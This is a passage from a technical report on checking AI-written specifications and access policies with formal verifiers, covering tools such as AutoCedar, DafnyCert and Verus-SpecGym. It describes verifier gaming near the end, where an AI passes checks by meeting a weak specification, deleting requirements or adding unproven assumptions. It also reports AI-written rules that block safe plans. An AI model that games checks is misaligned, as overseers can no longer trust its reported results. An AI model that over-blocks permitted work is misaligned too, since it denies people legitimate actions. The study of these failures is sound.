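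The choice of language alone therefore guarantees little. *AdaTrans* (2026) describes an AI system for translating C into Rust that used unsafe blocks in 1.19% of the programs that passed validation. A rule-based translator put 97.94% of its lines in unsafe blocks, so a reviewer would have to read almost all of its output.

Escape hatches can also direct human attention when an AI system uses them openly. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a suppression comment and marks likely bugs for a person to review. A stricter rule makes more sense for code that nobody will read. TACIT compiles agent-written programs in a mode that bans unchecked casts and other ways of losing track of capabilities, while trusted libraries may still use them.

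Banning unsafe blocks in a project doesn't remove them from the libraries it uses. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, show a short program that forbids unsafe code and still reads released memory. It uses ssh2, a Rust library that passes requests to an older C library. The program asks a server twice which login methods it accepts. The second request releases the memory that holds the first answer, but the types in ssh2 don't record this, so the compiler lets the program print the first answer afterwards. If the request function had required exclusive access to the connection while its answer was in use, the compiler would have rejected the second request.

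Momeu and Sen had AI agents audit 19 widely used Rust libraries and tools, most of which wrap C or C++ code. The agents found 213 bugs that cause undefined behaviour, meaning that Rust no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. To find such a bug, a reviewer has to compare the types a library declares with the rules of the C code beneath it, which may appear only in the documentation or the C code itself.

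## Turning written requirements into a target the verifier can check

A verifier needs a precise specification, but most organisations write their requirements in ordinary English. *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes the resulting dilemma. If a user can supply a complete formal specification of an access policy, existing tools can compile it into a policy without AI. If the user has only an English description, an AI system has to guess what the unclear parts mean, and there is usually no formal statement to verify the guess against.

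They also measured how well language models write policies when the English leaves little out. For each of 580 AWS access policies, a model wrote a description detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the policy. The same model, starting afresh, then wrote a policy from the description, and a solver compared it with the original. The best reasoning model, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, while the best model without reasoning managed 45.8% and the worst 15.4%. The reasoning models did much worse when asked whether a given policy would allow a particular request. They were right 59% to 68% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. All these models are now old, but the test was easier than real use, because each description came from a model that could see the original policy, and a real request leaves much more unsaid.

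An AI system can help write the specification too, in pieces small enough for a person to approve. AutoCedar (Vatsa et al., 2026) takes this approach.

### Approving requirements piece by piece

Suppose the clinic's requirements consist of three sentences:

1. Doctors may read the records of their own patients.
2. Nobody may read a sealed record.
3. Refuse every other request to read a record.

AutoCedar splits the document into sentences and tags each one, so that a reviewer can trace every later piece to its source. It then needs a schema, which defines the types, fields and actions that the rules will use. If the application already has a schema, AutoCedar uses that. Otherwise a language model proposes one, and a reviewer approves or rejects each declaration separately. If the reviewer approved a role for each user but no list of doctors for each patient, every later step would carry the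 clinic's original mistake. The clinic's schema has both, so a reviewer could still catch the mistake later.

Next, the model drafts a map of which requests each sentence affects. At the clinic, the first sentence gives one way to gain access, and the second restricts every way of gaining it. This structure isn't always obvious from the English. In Vatsa and colleagues' music app, band members may download tracks and "the producer may also download any track". That could mean that any producer may do so, or that only a producer who is also a band member may. The map shows which reading the model chose, and the reviewer has to approve that choice.

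AutoCedar also has to determine whether the document lists every way of gaining access. The clinic's third sentence answers this. Without that sentence, AutoCedar would prompt the reviewer for the answer.

The model then writes one Cedar condition for each sentence that sets a requirement:

```
sentence 1:   resource.patient.doctors.contains(principal)
sentence 2:   !resource.sealed
```

Before the reviewer sees a condition, Cedar's tools reject it if it uses an undeclared field, could cause an error, or permits either every request or none. These tests catch only conditions that can't be right, so `principal.role == "treating doctor"` would pass them all, even though the requirement says "their own patients". The reviewer sees each surviving condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from, and has to notice that the role doesn't establish that the patient is the doctor's own.

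The tags also help when someone finds a mistake later, because only the affected sentence goes back to the model and the other approvals stand. AutoCedar then recalculates the target and checks a new policy against the whole target.

### Floors and ceilings

AutoCedar calculates the target from the approved pieces by fixed rules, without using a model. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is a limit on what it may allow. Let L be the set of requests in any floor and U the set of requests that lie within every ceiling. With ⊆ for "is contained in", a policy meets the target if:

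```
L  ⊆  permitted requests  ⊆  U
```

The solver looks for a request in L that the policy refuses and a request outside U that the policy permits. If it finds neither, the policy passes. The floor, L, rules out a policy that refuses everybody. Such a policy would have satisfied the clinic's two earlier statements.

The clinic's floor combines its two conditions:

```
L:   p ∈ doctors(patient(r))  ∧  ¬ sealed(r)
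```

The ceiling depends on whether the document lists every way of gaining access. If it does, U is the same as L, and the policy must permit exactly those requests. If it doesn't, the only limit is the ban on sealed records, so U is simply ¬ sealed(r). The policy may then allow or refuse anything between the two. The clinic's faulty policy, which admits anyone with the role "treating doctor", fares differently in the two cases:

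| Check | The list of ways is complete | The list is left open |
|---|---|---|
| L ⊆ permitted | Fails: the policy refuses a locum on Ms Haddad's list | Fails for the same reason |
| permitted ⊆ U | Fails: Dr Osei can read Ms Haddad's record | Passes |

In the right-hand column, a model could fix the only failure by adding a rule for people on the patient's list and leaving the faulty rule in place. The new policy would meet the target, but every doctor could still read every unsealed record. The administrator originally asked that doctors be allowed to read their own patients' records, which leaves open whether other doctors may read them too. Whether the verifier catches the mistake therefore depends on how the reviewer answers one question about completeness.

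Calculating the floors can also reveal contradictions in the requirements. Suppose the clinic adds that on-call doctors may read sealed records in an emergency. The floor for that sentence would contain only requests for records that are both sealed and not sealed, so it would be empty. If someone had written both sentences directly into a Cedar policy, the forbid rule would have overridden the new permission, and on-call doctors would have been denied access to sealed records even in an emergency. AutoCedar instead identifies the smallest set of conflicting conditions and either returns it for revision or stops.

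### Writing a policy against a fixed target

AutoCedar has the model write a policy only after fixing the target. The model receives the schema and a plain-English summary of the floors and ceilings. When the policy fails a check, the feedback includes a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. For the clinic's faulty policy, a failed ceiling would return Dr Osei's request for Ms Haddad's record with an instruction to tighten, and a failed floor would return the locum's request with an instruction to loosen. Without such an instruction, a model may loosen a policy that already allows too much.

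The model can't change the target, so it can't get past a failed check by weakening a rule. If the model doesn't find an acceptable policy within the attempt limit (normally 20), AutoCedar returns nothing.

In a run on the requirements for CyberChair, a conference-management system, the model's first policy stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. After the model was told to loosen the policy, its second version passed all 79 checks.

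The loop is a variant of counterexample-guided synthesis, which predates language models. In the classical method, a program generates a candidate that handles every example collected so far, a verifier searches for an input on which the candidate fails, and that input is added to the examples. Once Dr Osei's request was among them, the program could no longer generate a policy that permitted it, so every round would narrow the search. But a language model can fix a fault after seeing the counterexample and then reintroduce it two attempts later. AutoCedar therefore checks each new policy against the whole target and warns the model when it starts repeating itself.

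This search isn't strictly necessary for the targets that AutoCedar calculates. Each floor is a valid Cedar rule, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors always gives a policy that meets the target. So the first half of the dilemma still holds, because a simple program can produce the policy once there is a formal target. A model may write a tidier policy, for example by stating a ban once instead of repeating it in every rule. But a model is only needed for targets from elsewhere, which can include looser requirements, such as that at least one request in some group must succeed. AI contributes most to AutoCedar by drafting the vocabulary, the map and the conditions.

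### How often the policies were right

Vatsa and colleagues first tested the search alone, on 221 tasks that came with a schema and a target. AutoCedar produced an acceptable policy for every task with both GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in fewer than three attempts on average and for less than five cents each. On 100 of the tasks, they varied what GPT-5.5 received:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average violations left | Total cost |
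|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and English description, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 | $1.42 |
| The same plus the target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 | $1.62 |
| Cedar's ordinary feedback, several attempts | 94 | 0.10 | $5.73 |
| AutoCedar's feedback, several attempts | 100 | 0 | $5.83 |

Seeing the target didn't help the model solve more tasks on the first attempt, but its failed answers were closer to correct, and repeated attempts then fixed most of them. AutoCedar's more explicit feedback accounts for the last six tasks, which is a small margin and was measured on only one model.

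A second test compared finished policies with reference policies, so it also measured whether the targets were right. Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases by compiling structured rules into Cedar and having a language model rewrite the same rules as English requirements. Given the English requirements and the correct schema, AutoCedar, using GPT-6-Luna, produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 178 cases. GPT-6-Luna did so in 132 cases when it wrote the policy directly.

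AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies met their targets. Nineteen of these policies differed from the reference policy, and in each case the target was wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor required access that the reference refuses, so the verifier would have rejected the correct policy and prompted the model to loosen it. In three, including one of the 17, a ceiling excluded access that the reference allows.

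A policy that passed was therefore right about 90% of the time, under fairly easy conditions. The English descriptions were more explicit than most real requirements, and the supplied schema removed the need to choose a vocabulary, a step at which a mistake like the clinic's can begin.

AutoCedar had to make that choice in a third test, which used existing requirements for healthcare, course-registration and conference software. Vatsa and colleagues prepared 316 requests with known correct answers. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Directly generated schemas could express 253, and their policies decided 109 correctly. Most of the difference came from the healthcare requirements. The directly generated schema for these could express more requests than AutoCedar's, but its categories were so general that they lost the distinctions that mattered,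 so the policy decided only 51 of 189 correctly.

Language models did most of the reviewing in these runs. AutoCedar lets either a person or a model approve each piece, but Vatsa and colleagues have not evaluated it with people in that role. Their small study of human readers only compared finished policies. The results show that breaking up the requirements helps even when a model approves the pieces, but not how well an administrator would do. A short condition beside its source sentence should be easier to judge than a whole policy, but Kaufman and Murali's programmers missed half of the wrong assertions, which were also short.

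### Translation without an approved target

Other systems leave out the approval stage. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes one that translates an AI agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and written policies into Cedar rules that limit what the agent can do. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. Cedar's tools reject rules that are malformed, contradictory or vacuous, and a smaller model judges whether the rest reflect the source text.

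The test used a policy of 88 rules and recorded runs of agents working with medical records. Other researchers had already coded 23 of the rules by hand, and this eliminated all violations of those 23. In the 300 runs on ordinary tasks with the hand-coded rules in place, the generated Cedar policy would have blocked another 167. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their policy covers more of the 88 rules, although they had also used Claude Opus 4.7 to copy some restrictions from the other team's code.

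The agent tried to change a record in 86 of those 300 runs, and the generated policy blocked it in 85. Some of these blocks may be correct. The rules that applied most often require the agent to restate which patient it means and to get confirmation before changing anything, and both requirements come from the written policy. But a policy that refused every change would have scored higher. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job, only what was blocked, so their figures don't show whether the rules were thorough or too strict. They could have tested this with a floor listing changes that must succeed. They warn that if generated policies are too narrow, developers may switch the protection off altogether.

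Some requirements can't become a target at all. AWS's translator for Dogwood, its extension of Cedar, splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express. AWS does this before translation because such a rule might otherwise turn into a policy that passes validation and enforces the wrong thing. Its examples include:

- acting in the customer's best financial interest, which places no condition on any particular action
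- refusing transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because Dogwood has no calendar
- limiting a customer to ten transfers a day across several simultaneous sessions, because enforcement covers one session at a time.

If Dogwood cannot express a rule, the organisation has to rewrite the rule, enforce it in some other way or leave it to people. Rules that Dogwood can express may still be ambiguous. For example, a limit of three transfers an hour could apply to each caller or to each account, and AWS advises authors to specify which.

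### Measuring what a sentence leaves open

In AWS's Dogwood service, authors have to find such ambiguities themselves. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, describe a way to find them automatically. A language model writes several formal versions of a sentence, and a solver arranges them by strength, where a stronger version accepts fewer configurations. The result is called an entailment graph. For the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", it could look like this, with ⇒ leading from stronger versions to weaker ones:

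```
certificate and signed token       ⇒  certificate  ⇒  any valid credentials
certificate and approved address   ⇒  certificate
```

The right version depends partly on its use. A company enforcing the rule needs a version strict enough that everything it accepts satisfies the sentence, while a customer relying on the rule needs one that assumes no more than the sentence guarantees. The method searches for both. To find the company's version, it starts with the strongest versions and moves towards weaker ones. At each step, a language model judges whether the additional configurations that the weaker version accepts would still satisfy the sentence, and the search stops when the model judges that they would not. To find the customer's version, it starts with the weakest version and moves towards stronger ones for as long as the sentence guarantees what the stronger version adds.

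Suppose the company's regulations require two independent layers of protection. The first search can't drop the token or the address check, because a certificate alone is only one layer. The second search reaches "certificate" and stops, because the sentence doesn't determine what the other layer must be. The two results enclose the meaning of the sentence:

```
certificate ∧ (token ∨ address)   ⊆   intended meaning   ⊆   certificate
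```

This has the same form as AutoCedar's condition, but it bounds the meaning of a requirement rather than the set of requests a policy permits. The configurations between the two ends combine a certificate with a second layer other than a token or an approved address. Whoever wrote the requirement can then be asked whether the second layer must be one of those two or whether any independent layer would do. If the service instead has to meet a payment-card standard that requires proof of authorisation for each payment, both searches end at "certificate and signed token", so there is no gap to ask about.

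A wrong "no" from the language model leaves the company with a stricter rule than it needs, while a wrong "yes" can let an unsafe version through. Acar and Goldweber prove that the first search always returns a safe version if the model never wrongly answers "yes". They machine-checked this proof, which can't show that a real model meets the condition.

In 20 cases about AWS configurations, experts judged every version chosen for enforcement to be safe. Majority voting among the candidates led to an unsafe version in 25% of cases, and having a model pick the most consistent candidate did so in 10%. The improvement seems to come from judging small differences, because when the same model judged each candidate as a whole, the choice was unsafe in 25% of cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another 30%.

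In a larger test of 152 statements, an AI judge flagged doubtful choices for the researchers to inspect. They confirmed that three were unsafe, and the cases the judge didn't flag may include more. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions and acted as the judge, so a single misreading could affect all three stages.

The current software also assumes that the strongest candidates are strict enough, which was untrue for ten of the statements. One logged exchange suggests how a weak version can survive. The requirement is for a Nitro server, a particular AWS design, but the search kept a version that requires only that the server type not be blank, at least in the paper's paraphrase. The model was right to keep that condition, because it was asked only whether an even weaker version would do.

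### Translating there and back

Another check takes less work because it needs neither a reviewer nor a set of candidates. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. The model does each step without memory of the previous ones. A solver then determines whether the two formulas are equivalent.

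They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas agreed for between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When the formulas disagreed, a model looked for the first faulty step and the system redid the work from there, up to three times. Agreement rose to about 85% with Claude. It was highest when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude looked for the faulty step, at 90.7% for traffic law and 94.7% for wildlife law. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first translation, largely because it was prompted to examine that step first.

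The clinic's rule shows how two formulas can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the first translation turns "their own patients" into the role "treating doctor". An accurate translation back into English would be "anyone with the role 'treating doctor' may read any unsealed record", and translating that into logic would give the same formula. The system doesn't use the original sentence again after the first translation unless the formulas disagree and it looks for the cause.

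Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between formulas doesn't guarantee correctness. They used a separate, smaller model to compare the original rules with the English translations of the formulas. It found an apparent change of meaning in about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29% of the rules whose formulas disagreed. That model also makes mistakes, but the difference suggests that disagreement is useful for choosing which rules a person should read first.

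### A company's policies as logic

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which formalises a company's written policies so that a solver can check a chatbot's answers against them. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the process in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model translates each part of a document into variables and logical rules, and the service merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. Experts can then inspect the rules in structured English. The service produces this English from fixed templates because a language model could introduce errors. Experts can also write tests, or have the solver generate situations for them to judge.

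The service checks an answer by having three language models independently translate it into logic. By default, it approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy. In a test with 1,689 decisions and no human correction of the policies, the service wrongly approved 10 answers. An and colleagues report this as 99.4% "soundness", a statistical measure that is much weaker than the guarantee of a sound verifier, which never accepts a violation. Only wrong approvals lower the score, so a service that refused every answer would score 100%. The service approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong, and it approved just 14.9% of the correct answers. Relying on a single translation raised the share of correct answers approved to 28%, but wrong approvals rose to 27.

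Human correction made a clear difference in a case study of an airline's refund policy. The document begins with a broad rule that denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. It lists exceptions much later, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The first translation treated both the broad rule and this exception as rules without exceptions. When a test described a passenger who had been denied boarding, the solver reported that the situation contradicted the policy and identified the two conflicting rules.

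Correcting the translation took several person-hours. On 62 test statements, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test was small, and the people correcting the policy had used about two thirds of the statements as they worked.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that reduce this manual effort, but they can't supply decisions the airline never wrote down. For example, its policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether a passenger who waited and then took the flight can still claim one.

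## Testing whether a specification says enough

When people approve a specification piece by piece, they can see a wrong condition, but a missing one is harder to notice. Several research groups have therefore developed ways to test the specification itself. Most of their methods apply to ordinary functions, whose specifications usually have two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and the postcondition states what must then be true of the result. For the refund function in the clinic's billing software, they could be:

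```
fn refund(payment: Payment, to: &Account, amount: Cents) -> (receipt: Receipt)
    requires  0 < amount <= payment.paid
    ensures   receipt.amount == amount
```

With P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and C(x) for the program's output on input x, the verifier has to prove:

```
P(x)  ⇒  Q(x, C(x))      for every input x
```

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if no input can satisfy the precondition, the verifier accepts any program, including one that sends every refund to the wrong account. This can happen through an ordinary mix-up, for example if one clause requires the amount to be positive and another, copied from accounting software that records refunds as negative numbers, requires it to be negative.

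An implication is also true whenever its right side is true. If receipts store their amounts as unsigned numbers, which can't be negative, the postcondition `receipt.amount >= 0` holds for every receipt, so again any program passes. Both specifications are vacuous. People can often detect this problem by using a verifier to try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true.

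The refund specification above is weak, though not vacuous. A function that issues a correct receipt but never moves any money would satisfy it.

### Comparing a specification with a reference

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A function should return a shortest list from a non-empty collection of lists. The AI-written postcondition requires the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but doesn't require it to be in the collection. Verus accepted the program that came with this specification, but would also have accepted one that returned [9] when the collection contained [1, 2] and [3].

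A trusted reference specification can expose such an omission. Let P₀ and Q₀ be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P and Q the AI-written ones. The two specifications are equivalent if four implications all hold:

| Implication | If it is false, the AI-written specification | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | excludes inputs that the reference covers | Weak | It covers only collections of two or more lists |
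| Q ⇒ Q₀ | accepts results that the reference rejects | Weak | The result need not be in the collection |
| P ⇒ P₀ | covers inputs that the reference excludes | Over-strict | It covers empty collections, which have no shortest list |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | rejects results that the reference accepts | Over-strict | If several lists are equally short, the result must be the earliest |

A more demanding precondition makes a specification weaker, because a program may do anything with inputs that the precondition excludes.

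Wang and colleagues had five models write specifications, and the proofs to go with them, for 762 functions. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are now old. Different combinations of model, prompt and generation system produced 13,716 files, and Verus accepted about half of them. Wang and colleagues then applied three further checks to the 7,081 accepted files that contained the requested function:

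| Check | Files it flagged | What a flag establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 104 | The precondition is always false or the postcondition always true |
| Test cases | 1,672 | Usually, a concrete case that the specification gets wrong |
| The four implications | 3,765 | Verus failed to prove at least one of them |

Of the accepted files, 42.3% completed all three checks without a flag, and 53.5% had at least one flag. For the remaining 4.2%, at least one check did not finish.

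More than half of the specifications were flagged, but some of these may be correct. A proof attempt can fail even when the implication is true, because the solver may miss a step. The comparison also includes inputs that both preconditions exclude, so it can fail because of a difference that would never matter. For 55% of the flagged files, a failed proof was the only evidence. Nearly all the others had a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity, and these make up about 24% of the accepted files.

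Acceptance rates were also a poor guide to which model wrote better specifications. When both models used the same generation system, Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's files 24 percentage points more often than Llama's, but Wang and colleagues found no clear difference in how well the two models' specifications matched the references.

Test cases also missed a good deal. Of the files that passed every case, Verus could prove only 63% equivalent to the reference. To find out what the cases missed, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes, each in a known direction, to specifications that had matched their references. The cases caught 82% of the changes, but none of the 72 that made a postcondition stricter. The correct outputs in the test cases came from running working programs, which already did whatever the stricter postconditions required. For instance, if a program always returns the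 earliest of several shortest lists, test cases built from its outputs can't show that a specification wrongly requires the earliest.

The reference can also be wrong. Among the files that failed the comparison, Verus proved that 1,599 specifications were at least as strong as their references, so they could have failed only by being too strict. Verus had also proved that the programs met these specifications, so some of the references may have left out a guarantee they should have included.

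Wang and colleagues used patterns like this to select 61 references for review and found candidate defects in 36 of them. Twenty of the 36 omitted a guarantee, and six were vacuous. Because they chose references that looked suspicious, these numbers don't show how common defects are in the other 701.

One of the 36, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be a number from the array. This is the same kind of omission as in the shortest-list example. Eleven accepted AI-written specifications, from five models, did include this requirement. When Wang and colleagues added it to the reference, ten of the eleven were equivalent to the corrected reference. The eleventh failed only because the comparison also considered empty arrays.

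### Changing the program to test the specification

Outside benchmarks, there is rarely a reference to compare a specification with, but mutation testing needs only the program and its specification. As in the planted-fault tests of smart-contract properties, a tool alters the program, for example by deleting a statement or replacing `<` with `<=`. If the verifier still accepts the altered program, the specification may be too weak.

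*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that changes code written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and checks whether Dafny still accepts it. The opening example is a function that should return the elements that two arrays have in common. Its postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. If the tool deletes the lines that add elements to the result, the function always returns an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it. The postcondition should also have required every shared element to be in the result.

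Specifications by experts can have the same fault. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) cites IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When other researchers switched off the code that discards duplicate requests, the system still passed verification. The properties that Certora proved for Balancer's pools had a similar gap because they did not limit what a user paid for a swap.

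Mutation testing is difficult mainly because many changes don't affect what a program does. Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 changed versions of 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specification ruled out 82% of the valid versions for which Dafny reached a verdict, but 30,459 versions survived. One person spent eight hours examining 284 of them and found that 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 77 exposed weaknesses in five specifications, and 50 remained unclear.

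### Proving that a specification is weak or strong

DafnyCert, which some of the same researchers developed, automates most of this work. Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same permitted input, and strong if it allows exactly one. The tool tries to produce a certificate showing that the specification is weak or that it is strong. The certificate is a file that anyone can check with Dafny.

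A certificate of weakness contains a second program that satisfies the specification and an input for which its output differs from the original program's. One benchmark function calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, though the benchmark had labelled the specification strong. DafnyCert replaced the function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

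For a certificate of strength, DafnyCert writes a short program that calls the function twice with the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny may use only what the specification guarantees about each result, and not the function's code, so it has to prove the following for every input x and all outputs y₁ and y₂:

```
P(x)  ∧  Q(x, y₁)  ∧  Q(x, y₂)   ⇒   y₁ = y₂
```

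A contradictory precondition would also make this true, so DafnyCert adds the statement "false" at the end of the short program and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. Because the solver could still miss a contradiction, Silva and colleagues have to assume that the precondition permits at least one input.

The tool automatically certified 91.3% of 3,910 functions from two Dafny benchmarks. An AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed all but four of the remaining certificates, at an average cost of 27 cents each. Its certificates had to pass the same checks as the tool's own.

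3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong. This ratio doesn't show how common weak specifications are elsewhere, because one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench, includes deliberately weak ones. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, replacing the whole function with one that returns default values, such as zero or an empty list, exposed 69% of them. In those cases, an AI system could have passed verification without doing any of the work.

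The certificates also showed that many of the benchmarks' labels were wrong. Among the VeriEquivBench files that contain a single function, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. A language model had been prompted to write a strong specification and then a weak one for each task, and the labels recorded which step had produced each specification. The other benchmark's labels, which people had assigned, were more accurate, though 19 of its 218 functions had a specification labelled strong that was weak.

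### When several outputs are right

A specification can allow several outputs without accepting anything that people would object to. If two lists in a collection tie for shortest, either is a correct answer to the shortest-list task, so a good specification should allow both. DafnyCert would certify that specification as weak. A rule for choosing between the lists would make it strong in DafnyCert's sense but over-strict, because it would reject correct programs that chose the other list. Similarly, if a booking system may offer a patient any free appointment, its specification doesn't need to determine which one.

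A strong specification can also be wrong, since the only output it allows may not be the intended one. Silva and colleagues found one such case among the functions with human labels. Its specification determined a single result for each input, but that result didn't match the task description. An AutoCedar target can be wrong in the same way.

DafnyCert is therefore most useful for finding places a person should check. A certificate of weakness includes two concrete outputs, and someone who knows what the function is for can often judge whether both are acceptable without reading the specification. For example, zero is plainly the wrong number of extra rungs for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463.

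### Testing specifications on known cases

Mutation testing and DafnyCert use only the program and its specification, not information about what people wanted. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gets that information from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each problem has a plain-English description and a set of official tests. Contestants can also try to break each other's solutions by submitting difficult inputs, called hacks. When a hack succeeds, the broken solution's output is a realistic wrong answer.

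The benchmark has 581 of these problems. An AI agent reads the description and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, which Agarwal and colleagues then run on four kinds of case:

| Case | Average number per problem | What the specification must do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 80 | Accept |
| Invalid input | 21 | Reject |
| Correct output | 78 | Accept |
| Wrong output | 55 | Reject |

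This method can handle problems with several right answers, because a specification passes if it accepts the correct outputs in the tests and rejects the wrong ones. In 489 of the problems, every input has exactly one correct output. Others allow more than one, such as a problem in which contestants select four sticks to form a rectangle and may print any of the best answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. The three open models in the test succeeded on 21.5% to 25.5%, and they often failed because their specifications did not compile. These results are from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

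The cases that a specification must reject made a large difference. Without them, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. One problem asks contestants to divide a range of numbers into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification checked only that the two numbers in a pair were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

The model could often solve, in ordinary Python, the problems for which it wrote faulty specifications. Agarwal and colleagues could test its Python programs for 187 of those problems, and it solved 153. It also performed inconsistently across three runs, writing a passing specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems but all three times for only 34.8%.

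When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test.

No finite set of cases can prove that a specification is right, and few organisations have anything like the Codeforces collection, which exists because contestants have an incentive to break each other's programs. Anyone with a verified program can use mutation testing, but a person then has to decide whether each surviving change matters. Mutation testing is meant to find specifications that accept too much, while the Codeforces cases can also reveal specifications that reject correct answers, as one of Gemini's did.

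### Pairs of safe and unsafe plans

An organisation can write a few well-chosen test cases of its own. For a rule that should block dangerous Terraform plans, two nearly identical plans are especially informative if the rule must block one and allow the other. The clinic's rule against deleting databases, for example, should block the plan that replaces the database to encrypt it but allow a plan that only increases its storage from 100 to 200 gigabytes.

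In *Avaliação simétrica de detecção e over-blocking na geração de políticas OPA/Rego* (2026), Rodrigues, Santin and colleagues prepared 30 scenarios to test AI-written Rego rules. Each scenario paired an unsafe plan with a safe plan that corrected one fault, usually by changing a single setting. A rule counted as usable if it passed Rego's syntax and type checks, blocked the unsafe plan and allowed the safe one.

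Five models wrote rules in two ways. In the direct method, the model received the unsafe plan and wrote a rule straight away. In the longer method, it first criticised the plan's security, then wrote a rule, and then had up to five attempts to correct any errors that the syntax and type checks reported. With three samples per scenario, this made 900 runs. The right-hand column covers only rules that Rodrigues and colleagues could test on the safe plan:

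| Model | Usable rules, direct method | Usable rules, critique and feedback | Rules that blocked the safe plan, critique and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 25.6% | 7.8% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 22.2% | 11.1% | 86.0% |
| o3-mini | 16.7% | 22.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10.0% | 4.4% | 38.3% |

With the longer method, every GPT-4o rule that could be tested blocked the safe plan, so none was usable. Testing only the unsafe plans would have made the longer method look helpful, because the share of GPT-4o's rules that passed the checks and blocked the unsafe plan rose from 85.6% to 92.2%. Four of the five models wrote a smaller share of usable rules with the longer method, although only GPT-4o's decline was statistically significant when Rodrigues and colleagues compared results by scenario. These models are now old, and newer ones may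 write narrower rules.

In one scenario, the unsafe plan had switched off a storage bucket's versioning, which keeps old copies of files. With the direct method, GPT-4o wrote two rules that dealt only with versioning, but they failed the type check. With the longer method, it wrote nine valid rules. Besides versioning, they required tags, encryption, access logs and several other things that the safe plan did not have.

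For 25 of the scenarios, Rodrigues and colleagues also prepared a version in which the scanner Checkov found nothing wrong. GPT-4o's rules from the longer method blocked 95.7% of these as well, so other weaknesses in the safe plans do not seem to explain why the rules blocked them. That explanation was plausible because the safe plans could still have weaknesses that a careful reviewer would want to block, and the prompts contained the unsafe plan but apparently did not name the fault that the rule should target.

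The critique probably encouraged the broader rules, since it asked for a list of everything wrong with the plan, but the experiment didn't test the critique and the error messages separately. The feedback covered only syntax and types, not whether a rule had blocked a safe plan. Rodrigues and colleagues propose adding that information. Someone would still have to supply the safe plans, and having to build and review each one by hand limited their own experiment to 30 scenarios.

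## How AI systems pass a verifier without doing the task

A weak specification does more harm when training has taught a model to produce whatever the verifier accepts. Verifier gaming means producing output that a verifier accepts without doing the intended task. For the clinic's refund function, this could happen in three ways:

- The function meets the letter of a weak specification. It issues a correct receipt but moves no money.
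- The model changes what the verifier has to prove. It deletes the requirement about the receipt, or it adds an assumption, a statement that the verifier accepts without proof.
- The output sets off a fault in the checking software, which reports success although no proof exists.

Ordinary mistakes can also get past a verifier, and they call for different remedies.

### Mistakes and rewarded shortcuts

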